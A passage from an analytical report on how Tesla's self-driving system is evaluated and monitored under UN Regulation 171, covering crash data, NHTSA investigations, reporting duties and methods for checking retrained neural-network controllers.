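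Other biases remain, so Benedetti did not conclude that the system is three times safer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, so many of the comparison cars lack modern safety features. Tesla also attributes a crash to the system only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, while manufacturers must report to NHTSA any crash where the system was on in the previous 30 seconds. Five seconds is long enough to capture a sudden swerve across a lane marking, but it may be too short when the system has gradually put the car in a bad position and the driver who takes over can't recover.

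These criticisms apply less to the comparison in Tesla's regulatory submission, which uses one crash definition and recent Teslas of similar age. However, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had also presented the marketing figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. American senators then asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated the claims, the crash definitions and the five-second window, according to the Office of Senator Markey (2026).

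### What American investigators have found

NHTSA has several open investigations into the American version of the system. One covers 2.9 million vehicles and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It began in October 2025 with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). By December NHTSA was examining 62 complaints, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Many of the drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically.

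Another investigation concerns sun glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. The car's software should detect when its cameras can't see well enough, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to do so or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla concluded that an updated version might have made a difference in three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

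Fatal crashes have continued. In June the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent American accident investigator, began examining a crash in which a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman. The car was reportedly in self-driving mode (ETSC, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further crashes reported to NHTSA in which one of Tesla's two systems was said to be on.

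None of these counts gives a crash rate, because they have no matching distance and depend on who files a report. Sixty-two complaints about 2.9 million vehicles could reflect a rare problem or a common one that few owners report. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility case were redacted or were requests for redaction, so outsiders can't easily investigate further. The investigations are more useful for identifying kinds of failure. For example, glare that blinds the cameras without triggering a warning is now a known hazard, and an authority can test for it.

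The visibility case also bears on the distance figures. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. If a manufacturer detects only a share d of the relevant events, a clean record supports a weaker limit:

r = 3 / (d × n)

If half of the events went unrecorded, 24 million kilometres with no recorded event would rule out only rates above one per 4 million kilometres. Tesla says that it and the RDW spent several months auditing its North American collision data, including whether the system had been on. Such an audit should catch mislabelled crashes, but not those that never met Tesla's definition.

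### Near-misses

Near-misses are much more common than crashes, so they can reveal a change within weeks. Tesla's submission relies heavily on one kind, the activation of automatic emergency braking. Its North American figures for 2025 can also be used to check how well these activations predict crashes in which an airbag deploys. The last two columns of the table show one count divided by the other.

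| Road | Fewer emergency braking events | Fewer airbag crashes | Braking events per crash, manual | Braking events per crash, with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 73% | 45% | 557 | 263 |
| Arterial | 80% | 69% | 383 | 239 |
| Urban collector | 81% | 50% | 304 | 115 |
| Local access | 84% | 40% | 344 | 94 |

On every type of road, emergency braking fell by more than crashes did. On local roads, emergency braking fell by 84 percent and crashes by 40 percent, so a regulator who assumed that both would fall equally would overestimate the reduction in crashes. The European figures show the same pattern, with 13.8 times fewer braking events but only 4.1 times fewer collisions.

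One likely reason is that the network brakes early for ordinary hazards, so the emergency system activates less often, while crashes caused by other drivers continue. Both systems may also miss the same obstacle, which would be more worrying. In each of the additional visibility crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the car lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. If emergency braking depends on the same camera images, it may not activate either, and a near-miss would then leave no record.

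Near-misses must therefore be calibrated separately for assisted and manual driving. Tesla has a formula that predicts a driver's collisions per million miles from behaviour such as hard braking, but its *Previous Safety Score Versions* shows that the formula excludes assisted driving.

### Driver interventions

Interventions are even more common. On Tesla's fixed routes, a test failed if the safety driver took over to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. There were more than 2,200 failed tests in about 22,900 kilometres, or roughly one every 10 kilometres. Customers' cars away from motorways had one collision per 4 million kilometres. Some of the difference arises because the routes were deliberately difficult and a single intervention at a junction could fail several tests. About a thousand kilometres on the same routes would probably be enough to show that a new version had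 halved the failures.

Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical, and the total would count a swerve towards a lorry the same as a missed bus-lane sign, so it can't be converted into a crash rate. About 7 percent of tests failed at stop signs and a similar share at bus lanes, where the usual consequence would be a traffic offence.

Intervention rates also depend on the driver. Tesla trains its European operators to use as little human input as possible, whereas a nervous customer may take over several times in an ordinary drive. As people grow to trust the system, they intervene less, so the figures improve even if the software doesn't. A former Tesla employee told Reuters that the distance between interventions at the company "would go up and down like the stock market", without consistent improvement.

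Engineers could learn more from lane-keeping interventions by calculating what would have happened without them. Each time a driver steers against the system, the car can record its position, its speed and the path the network had planned. Engineers can then simulate the next two seconds without the correction and count how often the car would have crossed a lane marking and how often it would have hit something. Most corrections would turn out to be unnecessary, but the rest would give an estimate of the controller's error rate, separate from the driver's skill in catching its errors.

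## How is the controller watched after approval, and what happens when it is retrained?

Paragraph 7 of Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to report serious crashes promptly and to send the approval authority a summary at least once a year. Neither duty covers errors that a driver caught, so a manufacturer that simulated the outcome of every driver correction would be doing more than the regulation requires. This gap matters most after an update, because retraining can change how a network steers on any road, and drivers' corrections would show a problem long before crashes did.

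### What the manufacturer must report

The manufacturer must run a monitoring programme that provides evidence of the system's safety in use, "to the extent feasible". It must also notify the authority of what UNECE calls a safety-critical occurrence, which is a collision in which someone needed medical help or an airbag or similar protective device went off. This duty applies if the system was switched on, even if it was on stand-by and not steering, at the time of the collision or in the five seconds before it.

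The original version sets out the following steps:

1. The manufacturer notifies the authority as soon as practical. The first notice may give only basic facts such as the place, time and type of accident.
2. It investigates whether the crash was related to the system and reports the result.
3. If the system was probably one of the causes, it describes any changes it intends to make to the design.
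4. If a remedy is required, the authority informs all other approval authorities.

This definition is wider than the one Tesla uses for its safety statistics. It would include the collision with the cyclist in the earlier example, which barely slowed the car. But the manufacturer has to report only what it becomes aware of. A car can record that an airbag deployed, but the manufacturer may never learn that a cyclist went to hospital.

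The third step is awkward for a learned controller, because engineers may know where the car left its lane but not why. In the UN talks on end-to-end systems, Japan has proposed exploring explainability as a way to find and correct root causes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until that work produces a usable method, engineers may be able to describe the remedy only as collecting more examples and retraining the network.

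### What the yearly table leaves out

The yearly report must contain at least five kinds of figure.

| Reported figure | What it misses for a learned controller |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical occurrences | Near-misses, and crashes without an injury or airbag |
| Number of cars, and distance driven with the system active or passive | Type of road, weather and light |
| Automatic stops for unresponsive drivers | Drivers who responded just before the stop |
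| Times the system switched itself off, by reason | Errors the system did not detect |
| Share of distance with the driver's speed setting above the detected limit | Whether steering errors increase with speed |

The table has no row for the times a driver steered against the system. Suppose 40,000 cars each use the system for 300 hours a year, or 12 million hours in total. At the earlier example's rate of one error per 1,000 hours, the network makes 12,000 dangerous errors a year. If drivers correct 999 of every 1,000, those 11,988 errors don't appear in the table. The report includes the remaining 12 only if they injure someone or set off an airbag.

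Suppose an update doubles the error rate. Uncorrected errors would rise from about one a month to two. Even without any change, about a quarter of months would have two or more, so the authority could not detect the change from that count. Corrected errors would rise from about 1,000 a month to 2,000, an increase too large to be chance.

The authority can obtain more data only if the manufacturer agrees. If the system changed significantly during the year, the report must at least give separate figures for each version.

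### Tighter reporting since 2024

The 01 series, whose Spanish text appears in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), adds several rows about drivers. Manufacturers must count how often the system locks drivers out for inattention, and how often it issues five eyes-on or five hands-on requests within ten minutes. They must also count how often someone switches the car off within five minutes of a lock-out, which could reveal drivers who restart the car to get the system back.

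Two rows on hands-off driving are more informative about the controller. One counts the times the car detected an approaching boundary and issued a hands-on request at least five seconds before reaching it, and the other counts the times the request came later. A rising share of late requests would be an early sign that a retrained network recognises difficult places less well. Boundaries the car never detected still go uncounted. Manufacturers must also report how many manoeuvres the car started and then aborted.

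The new version extends the five-second window to seven for systems that can start manoeuvres themselves. However, it may weaken the duty of prompt notice, which now covers occurrences that the manufacturer learns of through a monitoring programme. Read literally, the duty might not cover a crash that the company read about in a newspaper, although the authority can still request information about it.

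Several governments wanted to go further. UNECE lists a German and British proposal from July 2025 to amend the performance reporting requirements, and a German paper on in-service monitoring from that September. ETSC submitted a paper the same month on data recorders, which matter because a manufacturer can't report a correction that the car never stored. GlobalAutoRegs records that in April 2026 the drafters proposed another amendment to the paragraph on yearly reports, covering the tracking of manoeuvres started by the car, among other subjects. The 02 series keeps both kinds of report and sets "specific data collection metrics" for the periodic one.

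Authorities also have a better way to share what they learn from crashes. Under the 01 series, when a crash leads to a design remedy, the approving authority must upload an account in English of the incident, its cause and the remedy to DETA, a secure UN database. A new Annex 6 gives guidance on using the database. All 41 countries present voted for it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), and the original version has a matching annex.

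The exchange can miss crashes involving learned controllers, because a crash that nobody can explain may lead to no remedy, and then the duty to upload doesn't apply. A country that has only recognised another's approval can ask for the periodic figures in confidence, but the public can't. ETSC wants the EU to set up a road safety agency that would investigate such crashes independently.

For Tesla's system, the RDW has "for the time being" replaced yearly reports with monthly ones. RDW officials Gouweleeuw and Mostert also list monitoring requirements specific to each exemption. In June the RDW reported no relevant incidents. By 1 December it had recorded no relevant incidents that required it to intervene, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). If the new wording is deliberate, the RDW may have looked into some incidents and judged that they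 needed no action.

In May 2026 Britain proposed that manufacturers demonstrate their safety management system again at least every three years. Two days later GRVA had a revised text for the original version, based on the British paper, but the three-year requirement may have been changed or dropped. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the changes lists a new paragraph on safety management during operation but not the paragraph that was to contain the three-year interval.

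According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked that month what legal basis exists for duties that continue after production of a model ends, and who would carry them out if the manufacturer closed down. Under the 01 series, yearly reports stop when production definitively ends, although the cars may stay in use for another decade or more. A network with fixed weights can become less safe in that time, for instance if road authorities change how they mark roadworks.

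### How an update gets approved

Three sets of rules apply to an update, and the first covers identification. The manufacturer either gives the software that matters for approval an identifier, the R171SWIN, or declares the software versions to the authority. If a new version changes a unit's function in a way that matters under the regulation, its identification must change too.

The second is UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates. Regulation 171 requires compliance with Regulation 156, which obliges manufacturers to run a certified management system for updates. They must also assess and record whether each update affects anything covered by a type approval, so the manufacturer makes the first judgement. GRVA is still working on common identification rules for many vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* shows that one draft would drop a proposal to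 make Regulation 171 require the newer version of Regulation 156. In September 2026 GRVA put the amended package on the agenda of its next session.

The third is paragraph 11 of Regulation 171, which requires the manufacturer to notify the authority of every modification to the vehicle type. The authority then decides how to treat each modification.

| Treatment | When it applies | Testing |
|---|---|---|
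| Revision | Recorded details have changed, but appreciable harm is unlikely | None required |
| Extension | The authority requires more tests, or information on the approval certificate has changed | As the authority decides |
| New approval | The authority decides on this after consulting the manufacturer | A new assessment, though the parties may avoid duplicate tests |

The software identifier appears on the form that certifies the approval. An update that changes the identifier therefore seems to count as an extension of the approval, even if the authority requires no tests, and the authority must inform the other countries.

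A manufacturer could try to avoid all this by arguing that retraining doesn't modify the type, since the car may have the same network layers, sensors and declared capabilities as before. The argument is weak because the system's characteristics, which surely include how it steers, also define the type, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

The RDW must check any update to Tesla's system before release, according to CNA's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*. Gouweleeuw and Mostert add that the RDW assesses how updates affect the exemptions.

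In practice, the RDW has moved quickly. It treated the first November update as minor. It tested the second, which had a revised driving model, and found no negative or unforeseen consequences. The strength of that finding depends on the number of test runs, which the RDW has not announced.

The RDW was less probing in earlier correspondence. UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands* reports that when Tesla objected to a meeting about over-the-air updates, an RDW representative replied that the regulator did not want to go too deeply into technical details and did not question the quality of the process. A sound process is good evidence that an update to rule-based software changes only what engineers meant to change, but it offers no such assurance when a learned controller is retrained.

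### One error corrected, every weight changed

Suppose an approved network steers out of its lane at roadworks without cones. The manufacturer adds a few thousand recordings of such sites to the training data and retrains the network. This removes the error but also slightly changes every weight in the network, so the car could behave differently in an ordinary bend.

Much of the earlier evidence still counts, because it never concerned the weights.

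| Earlier evidence | Does it still count? |
|---|---|
| Failure analysis of cameras, wiring and steering motor | Yes |
| Proof that separate software limits the steering | Yes, for any network |
| Audit of the safety management system | Yes |
| Tests of driver monitoring | Yes, if it runs on separate, unchanged software |
| Track runs and road drives | Only as evidence about the old network |
| Comparisons between simulator and track | Only as evidence about the old network |
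| Distance driven by customers | Only as evidence about the old network and its drivers |

A manufacturer that puts a steering limiter outside the neural network has less to prove after each update. An authority could encourage this design by requiring fewer new tests when the limiter is strict.

People assessing a retrained controller can easily overlook the habits drivers formed with the old version. Someone who has used that version for a year knows where it tends to go wrong and holds the wheel more firmly there. If the new version handles those places well but errs elsewhere, the driver's experience may do harm by directing their attention to the wrong places.

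Retraining can make other behaviour worse. Researchers have known since the 1980s that training a network on new examples can overwrite what it learned from old ones, and they call the severe form catastrophic forgetting. Developers reduce it by mixing old recordings with the new. Even then, a new version that is better on average often gets some cases wrong that its predecessor got right.

Recent public evidence from cars is only indirect. A former Tesla employee described inconsistent progress, and crashes on local roads rose during 2025, but neither shows that retraining caused a particular error.

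Averages can hide such errors completely. Suppose the manufacturer runs both networks on the same 10,000 recorded scenes:

| | New network succeeds | New network fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old network succeeds** | 9,945 | 15 |
| **Old network fails** | 30 | 10 |

Failures have fallen from 40 to 25, but 15 of those 25 are failures the network did not have when the authority approved it. A summary with only the 38 percent improvement would leave them out, so an authority should ask to see those 15 scenes.

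### Four ways to check the new version

Repeating the full assessment after every update would be the safest course but the least practical. The original Dutch assessment took more than 18 months and over 1,000 test runs. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that Tesla balked at a €365,000 bill for five months of that work. The RDW approved two updates within two weeks in November. A full retest each time would delay corrections as well as new features, and customers would keep driving with known errors while they waited.

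Regression testing is cheaper. The manufacturer runs each new version through a fixed set of scenarios, including every failure found so far. This is good at showing that old errors have not returned, but it can't reveal errors in scenes outside the set. After many rounds of training, the network may also perform better on the set than on the road. The authority could limit this by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly.

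The pass mark also needs care. If a network succeeds in 99 percent of runs in each of 200 scenarios, its chance of passing all of them once is:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

A rule that allowed no failures would reject this network 87 percent of the time, even if the approved version was no better. It makes more sense to run both versions many times in each scenario and compare the results.

In trial running, sometimes called shadow mode, the new network runs in customers' cars without controlling them while the old one steers. Engineers count the moments when the new network plans a path out of the lane and the old one doesn't. The manufacturer needs 75,000 hours without such an error to show with 95 percent confidence that these errors are rarer than one in 25,000 hours, the invented limit from the safety case. The 40,000 cars in the earlier example would drive that many hours in less than three days.

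As with replayed recordings, small steering errors by the new network never build up. The cars' computers also need enough capacity to run both networks, and drivers' reactions to the new version remain untested.

A staged release covers both the steering and the drivers because the new network controls the cars, starting with a small share of the fleet. With 1 percent of the fleet, or 400 cars, collecting 75,000 hours would take about seven and a half months. With 10 percent, it would take about three weeks. A bad update could be detected much sooner if the cars recorded drivers' corrections. For example, if the new network made an error every 1,000 hours, the 400 cars would record one about every three days.

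Staged release exposes the public to an unproven network, and it can't replace the authority's decision, because even the first 400 cars need approved software. A sensible sequence would be regression tests in simulation, a few days of trial running, track tests aimed at the scenes where the two networks differed most, and then a staged release as a condition of the approval.

### Can "significantly" be measured?

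According to UNECE, the UN's 2024 guidance on AI in vehicles states that updates arising from AI should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. The guidance doesn't bind authorities, and its usefulness depends on what "significantly" means.

Any useful measure of how much retraining has changed a controller has to compare behaviour rather than count changed weights. Two networks trained from different random starting points can have entirely different weights and drive almost identically, and a small change to a few weights can sometimes alter a decision.

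The average difference between planned paths is easy to calculate but misleading. If the new path differs by 1 centimetre in 9,999 scenes and by 2 metres in one, the average is still about 1 centimetre, even though the 2-metre difference could put the car in the next lane.

The rate of newly introduced errors is a better measure, because an authority can set a threshold for it. The authority could treat every retraining as significant unless the manufacturer shows that new errors are rarer than, say, one in 250,000 hours. Showing this would take 750,000 hours of trial running without a new error, or about 23 days for the whole fleet.

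Even a strict threshold lets small changes accumulate. Ten updates that each added one error per 250,000 hours would together add one per 25,000, which is the safety case's whole allowance. The authority should therefore require a comparison with the version it originally assessed as well as with the latest one.

So "significantly" can be measured, but only for the conditions in which the two networks were compared. Twenty-three days of trial running in July would not test the networks in snow, so an update approved in summer might need another check before winter.

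### Remedies and withdrawal

The authority may withdraw an approval if the manufacturer no longer meets the validation requirements in paragraph 8. These include in-service monitoring, so a company that neglected its monitoring could lose its approval even if none of its cars had crashed. The authority may also withdraw approval if the cars it inspects do not meet paragraph 5, which contains the lane-marking rule. It must then notify the other countries immediately.

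Both powers are discretionary, and the authority normally checks production only once every two years. Regulation 171 describes no lesser penalty, but EU law lets national authorities require corrective measures, including recalls, for vehicles that pose a serious risk. The RDW says that it may investigate further or impose "appropriate measures" on Tesla.

Retraining a learned controller to correct an error is slow if the manufacturer tests the result properly. In the meantime, the manufacturer could leave the weights alone and tighten the steering limit, lower the maximum speed or disable the system at mapped roadworks. If the error came with an update, the manufacturer could restore the previous version, which the authority has already approved. But that would bring back the error that the retraining corrected, so the authority would have to decide which error is more dangerous. It could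 do so only if the manufacturer had counted drivers' corrections under both versions.
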